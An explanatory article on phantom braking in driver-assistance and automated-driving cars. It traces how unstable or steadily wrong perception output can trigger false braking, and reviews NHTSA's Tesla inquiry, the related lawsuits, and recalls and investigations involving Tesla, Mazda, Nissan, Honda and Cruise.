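# Phantom braking and erratic steering caused by unstable perception in driver-assistance and automated-driving systems

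## What is phantom braking, and how does a car turn an image into a brake command?

Phantom braking occurs when a car's driver-assistance or automated-driving system brakes although no hazard ahead justifies it. Typically, the car is on a clear highway with cruise control on, and it slows sharply for no reason the driver can see. The driver then presses the accelerator to regain speed. The main danger is a rear-end collision, because the driver behind has no reason to expect braking. One suspected cause is the perception software, which turns camera, radar or laser data into a list of objects on the road. This list sometimes changes from one moment to the next even though the road has barely changed.

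*Information Request ID PE22-002-02* (2024), a letter to Tesla from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), formally defines the alleged defect as the system braking "with no imminent collision hazard present" and the car suddenly losing speed. NHTSA divided the allegations into false collision warnings, unnecessary emergency braking, and excessive or unrequested braking. Only the last two are forms of phantom braking, because a false warning alone doesn't slow the car.

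The more familiar form of phantom braking is an unneeded slowdown by adaptive cruise control (ACC), which holds a set speed and a distance to the vehicle ahead. Tesla calls its version Traffic-Aware Cruise Control. ACC brakes routinely in traffic, so a false slowdown seems to the driver like an ordinary one without an apparent cause. This form can happen only while ACC is on.

The other form is a false activation of automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes hard when it computes that a collision is imminent. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), AEB in Tesla's cars keeps monitoring whether or not cruise control is on, and its braking comes with visual and audible warnings. Those warnings distinguish the two forms better than severity does. Drivers in the Tesla inquiry typically reported losing 10 to 20 mph in one to three seconds. Losing 10 mph over three seconds is a deceleration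 of about 1.5 m/s², which is normal light braking, while losing 20 mph in one second is about 9 m/s², close to the limit of tyres on dry asphalt.

Definitions of phantom braking differ on whether it includes false AEB activations. In its 2024 letter, NHTSA counted AEB among the systems in question "as relevant", but in its 2026 summary it treats the alleged defect as separate from AEB. The agency also ran a different kind of investigation, listed in NHTSA's *Closing Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2024) under the subject "Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking". A count of "phantom braking" reports can therefore include or exclude false AEB activations, so it is worth checking which definition the count uses.

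### One van, from sensor to brake

Carmakers rarely publish how their systems work, so the main example here is Autoware, an open-source software package for automated driving that has public documentation for every stage. It has the usual stages of a general automated-driving system, which *ADPerf* (Pham, Costa and colleagues, 2025) lists as sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control.

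Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and a van is 60 m ahead in the same lane, doing 25 m/s.

The sensors deliver data in frames. Each frame covers one time step and is either an image or one sweep of a lidar (a laser scanner that returns a cloud of 3D points). At ten frames a second, each frame lasts 0.1 s, and the car travels 3 m in that time. Pham and colleagues explain that a system running at this rate drops any frame that takes longer than 100 ms to process. An object can therefore go missing for a frame even if the system has made no recognition error.

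The next step is detection, in which a neural network takes the frame and outputs a list of objects, each with a position, size, class and confidence score. The entry for the van might be "truck, 60 m, 0.90". The classes in Autoware's *Perception component design* include car, bus, pedestrian, animal and unknown, plus two for things a car can apparently drive over or under. In the simplest design, the detector processes each frame independently of the frames before it.

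The system then discards detections that score below a confidence threshold. According to Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design*, the default lidar detector keeps objects that score at least 0.35, and one of the camera-only detectors keeps those that score at least 0.2. The designers planned a high threshold for camera-only detection to reduce false positives (reported objects that are not there), but version 2.0.0 doesn't apply one. The two detectors use different networks whose scores may not be comparable, so the lower threshold alone doesn't prove that the camera detector reports more false positives. Raising either threshold increases false negatives, which are real objects that go unreported.

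The tracker links the surviving detections of the same object across successive frames into a track. For each batch of detections, Autoware's tracker projects its existing tracks to the current time, matches the new detections to them, corrects the matched tracks, deletes old or overlapping ones and starts new ones. Tracking gives the van an identity and a speed. A single camera image provides neither, although radar can measure speed directly. Many trackers use a Kalman filter, which blends an object's predicted position with its newly measured one. When measurements stop, the filter can keep predicting, but the uncertainty grows at each step. Many trackers also use track confirmation, which requires a detection to recur, say in three of five frames, before the system acts on it.

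The predictor estimates each tracked object's path over the next few seconds from its past positions, headings and speeds. Autoware also uses the lanes of a stored map. The predicted path for the van runs straight ahead. If the van had been drifting over from the next lane, its predicted path might have crossed the car's, and the car could have started to brake before the van reached its lane. The predictor has less data for a newly created track, which has little or no history.

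The planner receives these predicted objects, which Autoware describes as things to avoid or follow, along with the car's own position and speed. It outputs a trajectory, which is a path with a speed at each point. The car is closing on the van at 5 m/s, so the time to collision (distance divided by closing speed) is 12 s, and a gentle slowdown to 25 m/s is enough.

If one entry in the list changes so that the object is stationary, the closing speed becomes 30 m/s, the time to collision falls to 2 s, and stopping within 60 m takes a steady deceleration of 30²/(2 × 60) = 7.5 m/s², which is emergency braking. The planner and everything after it work correctly in both cases.

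The last stage is control, which in Autoware's *Control component design* computes commands from the planned trajectory. Each command specifies a steering angle and its rate of change, along with speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). A gate limits abnormal values, such as a sudden steering change, before the command is sent to the vehicle. If the vehicle needs mechanical inputs, Autoware then converts the command into accelerator, brake and steering values.

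Real systems differ from this chain. An ACC often needs only the distance and speed of one or two vehicles ahead. In Autoware, AEB is one of the checks on the controller's output rather than part of the planner. Autoware's *Planning* offers a learned planner that replaces most of the rule-based modules, making it harder to identify the object that caused a given slowdown.

Autoware also sends the planner raw points from obstacles, bypassing the detector, so that the car can avoid things the detector can't classify. These points have no class attached. The designers want them to include curbs, walls and trees, but not grass, water splashes, smoke, newspapers or plastic bags. A car that brakes hard for a drifting plastic bag has phantom-braked, even though the bag was really there, because the bag was not a hazard.

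### Flicker and steady error

A perception output flickers, or is unstable, when it changes between frames even though the scene has barely changed. This can happen in four main ways.

- An object appears and vanishes. A dark patch under a bridge scores 0.33, 0.37, 0.34 and 0.36 in four successive frames. With a threshold of 0.35, the software reports an obstacle in the second and fourth frames and a clear road in the others.
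- A class changes. Someone pushing a bicycle across the road comes out as a pedestrian, then a bicycle, then an unknown object, and each class can carry a different predicted path. Repeated reclassification of this sort preceded the fatal Uber test-car crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.
- A distance or speed jumps. The detector puts the van at 60 m in one frame and at 52 m in the next. Taken literally, 8 m in 0.1 s is a closing speed of 80 m/s and a time to collision of 0.65 s. A tracker's filter exists partly to keep such a jump from going through at full size.
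- A lane line shifts. At roadworks the camera software fits its left-hand line first to the new paint and then to the old paint half a metre away. If the car steers for the midpoint between the two lines, its target moves a quarter of a metre sideways in one frame. This concerns cars that take their lanes from cameras; a car that takes them from a stored map has other problems.

Detector flicker is well established. Taherin, Cano and colleagues (2026), in *ALBIREO*, ran off-the-shelf detectors on 200 dashcam clips and found that brief misses were a frequent cause of lost objects. When their software filled these gaps with a predicted box for objects it had already confirmed, it scored 0.617 on a standard accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, against 0.572 to 0.578 for versions without the filling. These misses involved real objects disappearing, whereas phantom braking requires a false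 object to appear, or a real one to be given the wrong class, position or speed. The test also did not measure braking. The survey *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Perception* (2025) warns that jittery frame-by-frame output can spread to later stages and make a vehicle behave erratically, but it presents this as a design concern, not a diagnosis of any particular car.

Phantom braking can also come from a steady error, with no flicker between frames. Suppose the software mistakes a shadow for a stopped car for two seconds. At ten frames a second, that produces twenty consistent detections, so the track easily passes a three-in-five confirmation rule and the car brakes for nothing. A filter that compares one frame with the next will not help, because the error is the same in each frame. The detector has to stop mistaking the shadow for a car, or a second sensor has to show that the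 road is clear.

Simulations suggest that both faults matter. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), inserting a phantom obstacle triggered emergency braking in 41.8% of highway runs, and in 72.6% of those cases the phantom lasted less than 0.3 s, about three frames at ten a second. When a constant bias made the perceived distance too short, emergency braking became 46.2% more frequent. The experimenters introduced these errors deliberately, so the figures show how a controller reacts but don't measure how often cars on the road produce such errors.

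*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) compared brief and lasting perception errors in 18,356 simulated crossings of a junction without traffic lights. The simulation corrupted the perception output in six ways, including phantom vehicles, missed vehicles and delay. In the intermittent setting, the software decided at random whether to inject an error in each cycle of about 14.5 ms. In the permanent setting, it decided once, at the start, and any error lasted for the whole run. Intermittent errors raised the odds of a collision to 2.34 times the baseline, and permanent errors raised them to 3.86 times. Both settings had the same average share of time in error by design, so lasting errors look worse even at equal exposure. However, the study measured collisions with crossing traffic under a deliberately simple controller, and the ranking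 could differ for false braking on a highway.

### Who has to step in

A driver using driver assistance still has to watch the road and correct the system, even though ACC and lane-keeping may work the pedals and the wheel for an hour at a stretch. During a phantom slowdown, that means pressing the accelerator, as most of the complainants in the Tesla inquiry did. This works if the driver notices at once that the road is clear, but a driver who isn't sure may reasonably let the car brake. Other perception faults give the driver fewer signs that something is wrong. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) for a separate Tesla investigation, PE24031, concerns the system's alleged failure to detect that poor visibility had degraded it and to warn the driver.

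An automated driving system (ADS), such as the one in a robotaxi, does the whole driving task within set limits. Passengers have no duty to supervise it, and the driver's seat may be empty. The ADS therefore has to recover from false detections itself. It also cannot simply discount doubtful detections, because no one else will brake if one turns out to be a child. In test vehicles, the software attempts the whole task while an employee behind the wheel stands by to take over.

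### How anyone knows the cause

A driver who has experienced phantom braking knows that the car braked and that the road looked empty, but not what the perception software produced in the second before. The evidence about that output comes in three grades.

The strongest evidence is internal logs that an investigator has read. A log can show which object the software reported, when, and what command followed. In its 2024 letter, for example, NHTSA asked for the speed before and after each incident, the average deceleration, whether AEB had activated, any video, and the target detected. It also asked for the peak deceleration and duration of 148 slowdowns already classed as false positives. Even these data would not settle whether flicker was to blame. The single "target detected" for each event identifies the false object, and the duration covers only the braking, so neither shows whether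 the detection held steady or came and went. An investigator needs the frame-by-frame output to determine that.

A carmaker's defect filing ranks second. A company that recalls cars in the United States has to report the defect to NHTSA, usually with some account of the cause. The company's engineers have the logs and the source code, so their explanation is useful evidence. But outsiders generally see only the explanation, and the company has an interest in how the explanation makes it look.

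The weakest grade of evidence is a pattern in drivers' complaints. *Cause-and-Effect Analysis of ADAS* (2022) sorted such complaints by apparent cause. It separates a "false alarm", where the car brakes with nothing on the road, from a "recognition error", where it mistakes one thing for another, such as when cruise control brakes at shadows. But the driver only infers that the shadow was the cause, and the same event would count as a false alarm if the driver had not noticed the shadow. The complaint also doesn't show whether the shadow flickered across the detection threshold or the software misread it for two seconds straight. Publicity may also affect the number of complaints. In the Tesla case, NHTSA noted that complaint traffic coincided with a recall, the opening of its own inquiry and media coverage. Hundreds of similar complaints are good evidence that cars are braking for no visible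 reason, and can point to conditions worth testing, such as bright sun with shadows on the road, but they cannot identify the fault in the software.

Each case in the sections that follow carries the label of the best evidence available for its cause: logs, maker's filing or complaints.

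## What did the US inquiry into Tesla's phantom braking find?

NHTSA investigated phantom braking in Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y for more than four years and closed the case without naming a cause. The inquiry, PE22-002, never went beyond a preliminary evaluation, the first formal stage of a US defect investigation. The agency's Office of Defects Investigation (ODI) can upgrade such a case to an engineering analysis, as it did in EA22-002, a separate inquiry into how Autopilot keeps drivers engaged (NHTSA, 2024). Drivers' complaints are still the best public evidence of what caused the phantom braking.

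### The counts

ODI opened the inquiry on 16 February 2022. Over the previous nine months, NHTSA had received 354 complaints about cars from model years 2021 and 2022, and it estimated that there were 416,000 such cars. None of the complaints involved a crash. Owners said the braking came at random and often several times in one drive. By 4 May, when NHTSA (2022) sent Tesla its first list of questions, it had received 758 reports. When the agency closed the inquiry on 29 June 2026, the totals were 1,182 complaints and 695,000 cars. The model years hadn't changed, so the extra cars are probably mostly 2022 models that Tesla built after the inquiry opened.

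NHTSA said it had 354 complaints when it opened the inquiry, but its closing summary puts that number at 314 and gives no reason for the change. Part of the gap may come from the starting date, since the opening count covered the previous nine months, while the closing summary describes a trend that began in November 2021. NHTSA also seems to have removed some reports. It attached lists of report numbers to its opening and closing documents, and several numbers from the 2022 list, such as 11419673 and 11435659, are missing from the final list of 1,182. Those reports may have been duplicates or complaints about something else.

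The table in the closing summary lists 1,182 complaints that owners sent to NHTSA and 25,731 reports from Tesla. The total is 25,900 because NHTSA removed 1,013 duplicates, so most people who complained to NHTSA had apparently complained to Tesla as well. The table lists zero crashes, fires, injuries and deaths.

In a column headed "Other", NHTSA gives 3,547 as the number of distinct vehicle identification numbers, but it doesn't specify which reports these cars belong to. If they account for all 25,900 reports, about 0.5% of the 695,000 cars had at least one report, and those cars averaged about seven each. That is possible because NHTSA told Tesla in its 2022 letter to count repeated incidents in one car separately, and to count multiple reports of one incident separately. If every report came from a different car, the share of cars with a report would be 3.7%. Neither percentage measures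 how many cars braked for no reason, because many drivers probably never report a brief slowdown.

### What the cars did

The typical loss of 10 to 20 mph in one to three seconds implies an average deceleration between about 1.5 and 8.9 m/s². NHTSA did not report which speed losses went with which times, so possibly no car lost 20 mph in one second. Vehicle Service Pros' *NHTSA requests Tesla response by June 20 on 'Phantom Braking'* quotes a Model Y owner whose car went from 80 to 69 mph in less than a second, a deceleration of at least 4.9 m/s². That is hard braking, but the time is presumably the owner's estimate, and people are bad at timing short, alarming events.

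The drivers reported no vehicle ahead in their lane that could have triggered the braking, and the cars did not stop completely or leave their lanes. Many complaints describe braking on fast roads in sunshine, with shadows on the road.

Shadows are the best evidence in the complaints of what the software got wrong, because software can misinterpret a shadow in a camera image, whereas radar doesn't detect shadows. The evidence is still weak, because people often use cruise control on open highways in good weather, where shadows are common anyway. To show that shadows matter, NHTSA would have needed to compare drives with false braking to similar drives without it, and it published no such comparison.

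### What NHTSA asked Tesla

In the 2022 letter, NHTSA asked Tesla directly about perception, requesting test results for shadow patterns, glare on the horizon, metal bridges, curves, dirty or snow-covered cameras, and confusion in detecting or classifying objects. It also asked how long before a predicted collision the emergency brakes come on and how hard they can brake. For each incident, it requested the data logs, any images and the target the system had detected. It told Tesla to give the cause, failure mechanism and driving situation separately for each condition that can lead to unnecessary braking. A full answer to this last request could show whether the detections flickered, stayed wrong for seconds at a time, or were correct all along.

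In its first letter, NHTSA defined the alleged defect to include missed emergency braking as well as false warnings and unneeded braking. It dropped missed braking from the definition in its second letter, dated 11 July 2024, and excluded emergency braking altogether in its closing summary. By the end, the inquiry covered only unexpected slowdowns while cruise control or one of Tesla's more advanced driver-assistance functions was on.

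The second letter updated the incident data to July 2024 and added a comparison group of Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2023 and 2024. NHTSA had been working on the letter since at least 14 May, the date of the earliest version in the file. It gave Tesla until 15 August 2024 to reply.

NHTSA's most revealing request concerns 148 clips "determined to be false positive slowdowns events in Investigation #3". NHTSA linked this request to an earlier question about Tesla's own tests and analyses. So it appears that Tesla or a contractor had run several investigations, reviewed recordings of slowdowns in one of them, and judged 148 to be unjustified. This is the firmest public evidence that some of the braking was false, rather than a response to something drivers had overlooked, such as a car about to merge.

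"False positive" here describes the slowdown, and the clips don't show what caused it. The detector may have reported a car that wasn't there or placed a real car in the wrong lane, or the planner may have overreacted to a correct detection. NHTSA also didn't publish how many recordings the investigators reviewed, so the count of 148 can't be converted into a rate.

Tesla evidently answered at least some of these questions, because ODI analysed data from the company. The first answer was due on 20 June 2022. Electrek quotes NHTSA's demand for a redacted version of every document containing confidential information, but no redacted answer seems to have become public. The file for EA22-002 has a similar gap. It includes a 2022 memo about an incomplete public posting and a 2023 memo about a confidential response from Tesla.

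NHTSA disclosed that, according to Tesla's data, some of the behaviour in the complaints and field data coincided with Tesla's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. The switch is therefore a possible cause, but it could have led to false braking in more than one way. Without radar, the software might have started to act on intermittent camera detections, or on steady misreadings that radar would previously have contradicted. The timing is also inexact, because NHTSA dates the rise in complaints from November 2021, several months after the switch. That delay might reflect a later software version, the time it took for new cars to reach customers, or the publicity that autumn.

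The public documents name no perception fault. They don't establish that flicker caused even one of these slowdowns, and they don't rule it out.

### Do the reasons for closing hold up?

NHTSA closed the inquiry because reports had declined and the demonstrated hazard was low. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reported the closure on 2 July. There was no recall, and the agency lists no action by the manufacturer.

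The agency linked the decline in reports to two firmware updates. Tesla released version 2022.4.5.1 in February 2022 and version 2022.4.5.17 in March, both aimed at parts of the programming that affect unexpected deceleration. Incident reports later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026, even though the number of cars had grown.

But complaints continued immediately after the updates. The count rose by 404 between 16 February and 4 May 2022, or about 37 a week, and by only 424 over the next four years, or about two a week. These numbers are approximate because NHTSA later removed some complaints from the list. The updates may well have worked, since some of the spring complaints must have described earlier events and not every car gets new software on the day it is released. But publicity could also explain the pattern, if it prompted a burst of complaints about a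 problem that then continued at its old rate.

Complaints seem to have clustered sharply around the publicity that NHTSA had noted, which included a Tesla recall (21V-846). The agency appears to number complaints about all makes of car in the order they arrive, and more than half of the 354 numbers on the 2022 list fall in the last 4% of the list's range. Most of these complaints therefore seem to have arrived shortly before the inquiry opened in February 2022. According to Electrek, the Washington Post published a widely distributed report on phantom braking that month. Publicity can't explain all the complaints, though, because NHTSA had counted 99 by the end of 2021, before that report came out.

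A much better test would compare the number of false slowdowns per mile driven with the system on, before and after the updates. NHTSA could have attempted this if Tesla answered its letters in full. In 2022 the agency asked how many miles each car had covered with the system on, and in 2024 it asked for data on the newer cars. Its closing summary contains no rate per mile and no comparison with the newer cars.

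Even if the updates stopped the unwanted braking, this wouldn't show that perception had been at fault. Tesla could have retrained the detector, required more frames before accepting an object, or limited how hard the car brakes for low-confidence detections. Retraining changes what the detector reports, while limiting the braking would leave the false detections in place and only make them less noticeable to the driver. NHTSA doesn't specify which parts of the program the updates changed.

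NHTSA found that the cars stayed in their lanes and that the gap to the vehicle behind didn't shrink enough to cause a collision. Simple arithmetic can test the claim about the gap. In the harshest case in the typical range, a Tesla drops from 70 to 50 mph in one second and then holds that speed. If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, the gap shrinks by about 9 m before they brake. A driver following two seconds behind started with 63 m and has plenty of room. A driver only half a second behind started with less than 16 m, has about 7 m left, and must brake at roughly 6 m/s² to avoid a crash. In the mildest case, a drop of 10 mph over three seconds, the gap shrinks by less than 2 m before the driver behind reacts.

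So the absence of crashes among 25,900 reports is believable, and the hazard was probably low for most drivers on most days. But the safety margin depends on the driver behind keeping a reasonable distance and the Tesla's driver pressing the accelerator quickly. If the Tesla's driver trusts the car and lets it keep slowing, the gap to the car behind would close faster than in this calculation. A crash could also have gone uncounted if the driver reported it only to an insurer or never connected it with the cruise control.

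NHTSA said that closing the inquiry is not a finding that no safety defect exists, and it reserved the right to act later. The decision fits the purpose the agency stated at the start, which was to determine the scope and severity of the problem. Finding the cause would have meant publishing, or at least describing, what the software had detected.

### The lawsuits

Owners in the United States and Australia have sued Tesla over phantom braking. The American suits concern the same model years as the inquiry but make broader claims. In Alvarez Toledo v. Tesla, filed in California on 26 August 2022, the plaintiff alleges that both Autopilot and automatic emergency braking can engage "randomly and unexpectedly", as *Tesla Hit with Class Action Over Alleged Sudden Braking Defect* reports. *Tesla Phantom Braking Class Action Lawsuit Includes Model 3, Model Y* describes a second suit, Costello v.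 Tesla, in which two North Carolina owners allege that their cars braked suddenly and that Tesla knew of the problem before it sold the first of these vehicles.

The Costello plaintiffs also allege that the defect brings cars to a complete stop in the road, whereas NHTSA found that the cars in its complaints did not stop completely. Both could be right, because the lawsuits cover emergency braking and NHTSA's closing summary does not. The closing of PE22-002 therefore doesn't refute the claims about emergency braking. Tesla acknowledges in its owner's manual that emergency braking can be inappropriate or badly timed, for example when there is debris on the road or a vehicle is partly in the car's path. The plaintiffs reply that Tesla buried this warning in small print and made it too vague to be useful.

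No known judgment in either case decides what caused the braking. Other Tesla cases show that US owners who want to sue as a group also face procedural obstacles. In 2023, a federal judge in California sent four owners with claims about Autopilot advertising to individual arbitration. They had accepted an arbitration clause when they bought their cars on Tesla's website (Carrier Management, 2023). A federal appeals court later broke up a certified class in a case over self-driving advertising. *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* (Chiem, 2026) reports that the court found no proof that all class members had seen the same statement on Tesla's website. Neither ruling concerned braking, but the arbitration clause could affect anyone who bought a car the same way.

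The Australian case is more likely to produce evidence about the software. The law firm JGA Saddler filed it in the Federal Court in February 2025, with money from the litigation funder Woodsford. It covers Model 3 and Model Y cars built since 2021 with Tesla Vision, the company's camera-based system, according to pv magazine Australia's *Tesla hit with class action around phantom braking* (2025). Besides phantom braking, the owners complain about battery range and Tesla's promises of self-driving. Tesla denies misrepresenting its product.

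So far, the parties have mostly argued over documents. In May 2026, lawyers for about 10,000 owners told the court that Tesla had produced only 2,000 documents in eight months, which the judge, Tom Thawley, called "gobsmacking" (Kaye, 2026, *Australian judge criticises Tesla for ‘gobsmacking’ slow progress in class action lawsuit*). Tesla's lawyer replied that the defence had reviewed about 100,000 documents by hand, had about 75,000 left, and was worried about exposing confidential material. Thawley gave the company until 31 July to finish. He said the case would require engineering reports and any investigations that Tesla "may or may not" have carried out. NHTSA's request for the 148 clips indicates that Tesla carried out at least one.

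At the next hearing, on 1 September, the owners' lawyers said Tesla's documents still lacked crucial technical information. Thawley proposed appointing an independent expert with access to Tesla's internal engineering platforms, and said he might order this over the parties' objections. The owners' lawyer liked the idea, and Tesla's lawyer said his side would consider it. There has been no trial, and Reuters' *Judge may order expert access to Tesla engineering systems* (2026) gives 12 November as the date of the next hearing.

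An expert with that access could look for the software's frame-by-frame output before a false slowdown. NHTSA never published this data, and it may no longer exist. Tesla told the court that its engineers work on live platforms, which they edit continuously and which keep no record of past states. The company was explaining why it couldn't hand over conventional documents, and it may store vehicle logs elsewhere. If it doesn't, even an expert with full access might be unable to reconstruct what a car's software reported in 2021.

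## In which other cases has false braking been traced to perception?

Tesla has given the clearest account of unstable perception causing false braking. It did so in an October 2021 recall over false collision warnings and false emergency braking, four months before NHTSA opened its inquiry into the company's cruise-control slowdowns (PE22-002). Mazda, Nissan, Cruise and Zoox have also explained false braking in their vehicles, but none describes an output that changed from frame to frame. Among these companies, Honda has drawn the most crash allegations over its cars, and nobody has published a cause.

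### Tesla's recall of October 2021

Late on Saturday 23 October 2021, Tesla sent a software update to owners who were testing a beta version of Full Self-Driving, its most advanced driver-assistance package. Complaints of false warnings and false braking began the next morning. In Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), the company's explanation runs in this order:

1. The update, firmware 2021.36.5.2, introduced a communication fault between two chips in the car's computer.
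2. The fault occurred when the car woke from Sentry Mode or Summon Standby Mode, during which one of the chips sleeps to save power.
3. The neural networks that process video on that chip could then run "less consistently than expected".
4. This inconsistency could produce "negative object velocity detections" when other vehicles were present.
5. Those velocities could in turn lead to false collision warnings and false AEB.

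The wrong velocities arose around other vehicles, so the software had apparently misjudged the motion of a real car rather than detecting one that wasn't there. Tesla didn't define "negative", but it probably means that the software judged a vehicle driving ahead to be moving towards the Tesla.

The van from the first section shows how uneven processing could do this. It is 60 m ahead, and the gap shrinks by 0.5 m per frame. Suppose the networks miss six frames, and the software treats the next measurement as if it came 0.1 s after the last one instead of 0.7 s. The gap has shrunk by 3.5 m, which looks like a closing speed of 35 m/s. The car is travelling at 30 m/s, so the van seems to be reversing at 5 m/s, and the calculated time to collision falls from about 11 s to 1.6 s. Tesla didn't publish its arithmetic, and the real error may have arisen some other way.

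This case counts as flicker, with one reservation. Tesla attributed the error to networks that ran inconsistently, a process that varied over time while the road did not, and no other filing comes as close to describing flicker. But Tesla didn't describe the output frame by frame, so an estimated velocity could in principle have gone negative and stayed there for several seconds.

Tesla diagnosed the fault in less than a day. Within hours of the first reports, it cancelled the update on cars that hadn't installed it, and on the others it switched off the collision warnings and emergency braking or restored older software. By Sunday evening its engineers had "deterministically reproduced" the fault, meaning they could make it happen at will. They tested a corrected version overnight and began sending it out on Monday morning. It repaired the link between the chips, and with it installed the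 engineers could no longer produce the fault. This is better evidence for the diagnosis than a drop in complaints after an update that changed several things at once, and I consider it good evidence. But the public has only Tesla's account of these tests, so the case is labelled "maker's filing".

This fault was much easier to trace because it appeared on a known date, in one software release, on a small group of cars whose owners had signed up as testers. Claims Journal (2021) reported that the recall covered 11,704 cars, and Tesla later amended the number to 11,728. Tesla had 39 customer reports that related or might relate to the fault, and knew of no crashes or injuries. By 12 November every car had the corrected software.

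The recall shows that a Tesla's perception software can misjudge a vehicle's speed badly enough to trigger the brakes. The recalled release can't explain the 1,182 complaints in PE22-002, because most came from ordinary owners who never had it, and the complaints continued long after Tesla withdrew it.

### Obstacles that weren't there: Mazda and Nissan

In December 2019 Mazda recalled 35,390 Mazda3 cars from model years 2019 and 2020 because they could brake to a stop for no reason. Mazda's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 19V-907* (2019) attributes this to "incorrect programming" in the emergency braking system's control software, which could make the car falsely detect an obstacle ahead. Mazda estimated that about 350 of the recalled cars, or 1%, had the defect. It reported no injuries or deaths and gave no totals for complaints or crashes.

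Mazda's engineers needed more than three months to find the fault, largely because they lost the evidence from the first case, reported from Canada on 17 May 2019. They recovered parts from that car, but the owner had kept driving it and newer data had overwritten the record of the incident, so on 5 August they gave up on finding the cause of that case. They found the programming errors on 28 August using parts from later cases. Mazda made a first correction in September, decided that further changes were needed, and put the improved software into production on 23 October.

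The explanation omits what the software mistook for an obstacle and for how long. The errors were in the control software, which ran in the car's body control module, so the sensors may not have been at fault. The radar or camera may have reported something harmless that the software wrongly classified as an obstacle. Either way, the car responded to an obstacle that wasn't there. The filing contains no evidence of flicker. Dealers reprogrammed the cars, and some early ones also needed their instrument clusters reprogrammed or replaced. A tracker page, *Emergency braking can activate unexpectedly*, lists the recall as 94.54% complete.

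Nissan's *Automatic Emergency Braking (AEB) Voluntary Service Campaign* (2019), a bulletin to dealers, attributes false braking to "certain types of railroad crossings and metal overpasses" that the radar and driver-assistance software could mistake for obstacles. Metal reflects radar strongly, and a radar that measures height poorly can mistake a bridge over the road for a vehicle stopped on the road.

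The false detection in the Nissan case looks steady. According to Nissan, the system warns the driver first and brakes only if it "continues to detect an obstacle" and the driver does nothing, so the false detection has to last at least as long as the warning. It also occurs at a particular kind of place, such as an overpass, which is a fixed structure. The detection might drop out for occasional frames while a tracker bridges the gaps, but Nissan did not mention this.

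The fix was new software for the radar and the driver-assistance computer. At first, Nissan offered it only to customers who had experienced a problem and whose warranty hadn't expired. In March 2019 the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, petitioned NHTSA, arguing that this was inadequate and that Nissan was treating a safety problem as a performance update. On 27 August Nissan extended the offer to all owners of the affected 2017 and 2018 Rogue, Rogue Sport and Rogue Hybrid models. According to the bulletin, this was not a safety recall.

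NHTSA granted the petition anyway and opened an investigation two weeks later. After removing duplicates, NHTSA's *False Automatic Emergency Braking* (2019) counts 553,860 vehicles, 843 complaints, 14 alleged crashes and five injuries, such as whiplash and bruising. Nissan's bulletin lists 583,175 vehicles, about 29,000 more, and neither document explains the difference. NHTSA set out to determine the cause and frequency of the false braking and whether Nissan's fix was suitable. It doesn't seem to have published an answer, and the investigation apparently remains open seven years later.

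The Nissan case therefore depends on Nissan's own statement, which NHTSA has neither confirmed nor rejected. The statement is informative because Nissan knew which software it had changed, but the company also had an interest in describing the problem as limited to "rare instances and unique roadway environments".

### Honda: many complaints and no stated cause

NHTSA began investigating Honda's emergency braking system on 21 February 2022, five days after it opened the Tesla inquiry, according to the agency summary reproduced in *Forward Collision Avoidance*. Owners of the CR-V and the Accord said that their cars braked suddenly with nothing visible in the way. In 2024, the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis and extended it to newer model years. The investigation now covers almost three million vehicles, according to Quartz's *U.S. auto safety regulators expand probe into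 Honda Accord and CR-V vehicles*.

By then NHTSA had 1,294 complaints of its own. After combining those with Honda's records and removing duplicates, it counted 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that "may relate to the alleged defect". Daily Hornet's *93 Injuries Linked to Honda CR-V and Accord Phantom Braking* gives the total number of complaints as 2,876 and describes the 93 as people hurt in the 47 crashes. That description is doubtful, because NHTSA counted injury incidents separately from crashes, and at least 46 of them must have involved no crash. Presumably the braking itself hurt people, perhaps by throwing them against their seat belts.

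Honda told NHTSA that some customers possibly had an "inadequate understanding" of the system and its limitations. Many owners reported that dealers couldn't reproduce the braking or told them it was normal. Both accounts could be accurate. If the system brakes for a car that is turning out of the lane ahead, an engineer may see it working as designed while the driver sees it braking for no reason. A dealer's failure to reproduce the braking is weak evidence that the system worked properly, because a short test drive is unlikely to recreate the light, traffic and road of the original incident.

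Honda similarly argued to a jury that a perfect system is impossible and that problems with the system don't make it legally defective, according to the Miami Herald. This may be a fair legal point, but it doesn't establish what the cars' sensors reported.

A smaller inquiry concerns the Honda Insight and Passport. NHTSA upgraded it in January 2025 and estimated that it covered 295,125 vehicles, according to the agency's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025). TFLcar's *NHTSA Intensifies Investigation Into Honda Insight, Passport Over Automatic Braking System Problem* (2025) puts the number of reports at 475, including three of crashes, two of which allegedly caused injuries. Honda again pointed to customers' understanding of the system. There is no known recall or closing document for either inquiry, and both belong in the lowest grade, complaints.

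### Robotaxis that brake too hard: Cruise and Zoox

The published causes of false braking in robotaxis are hardly more precise than those for private cars, even though robotaxi operators own the vehicles, keep detailed data, and have to report many crashes to NHTSA under a standing order.

Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, came under investigation in December 2022 after three rear-end collisions in which its cars had braked hard in response to someone approaching quickly from behind. NHTSA later examined 7,632 hard-braking events and found in *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024) that Cruise vehicles had contributed to ten crashes. Four of them injured a vulnerable road user, a category that includes cyclists and pedestrians. NHTSA selected the 7,632 events using thresholds such as the rate of deceleration, "without regard to the appropriateness of the braking", so the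 total would include correct stops and is not a count of phantom braking.

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* (2024) covers all 1,194 vehicles in the US fleet and lists three ways in which unexpected braking could occur:

- The software mispredicted the path of a vehicle or cyclist close behind.
- The sensors lost precision because that road user was so near.
- The software responded wrongly to a perceived risk ahead that had nothing to do with the road user behind.

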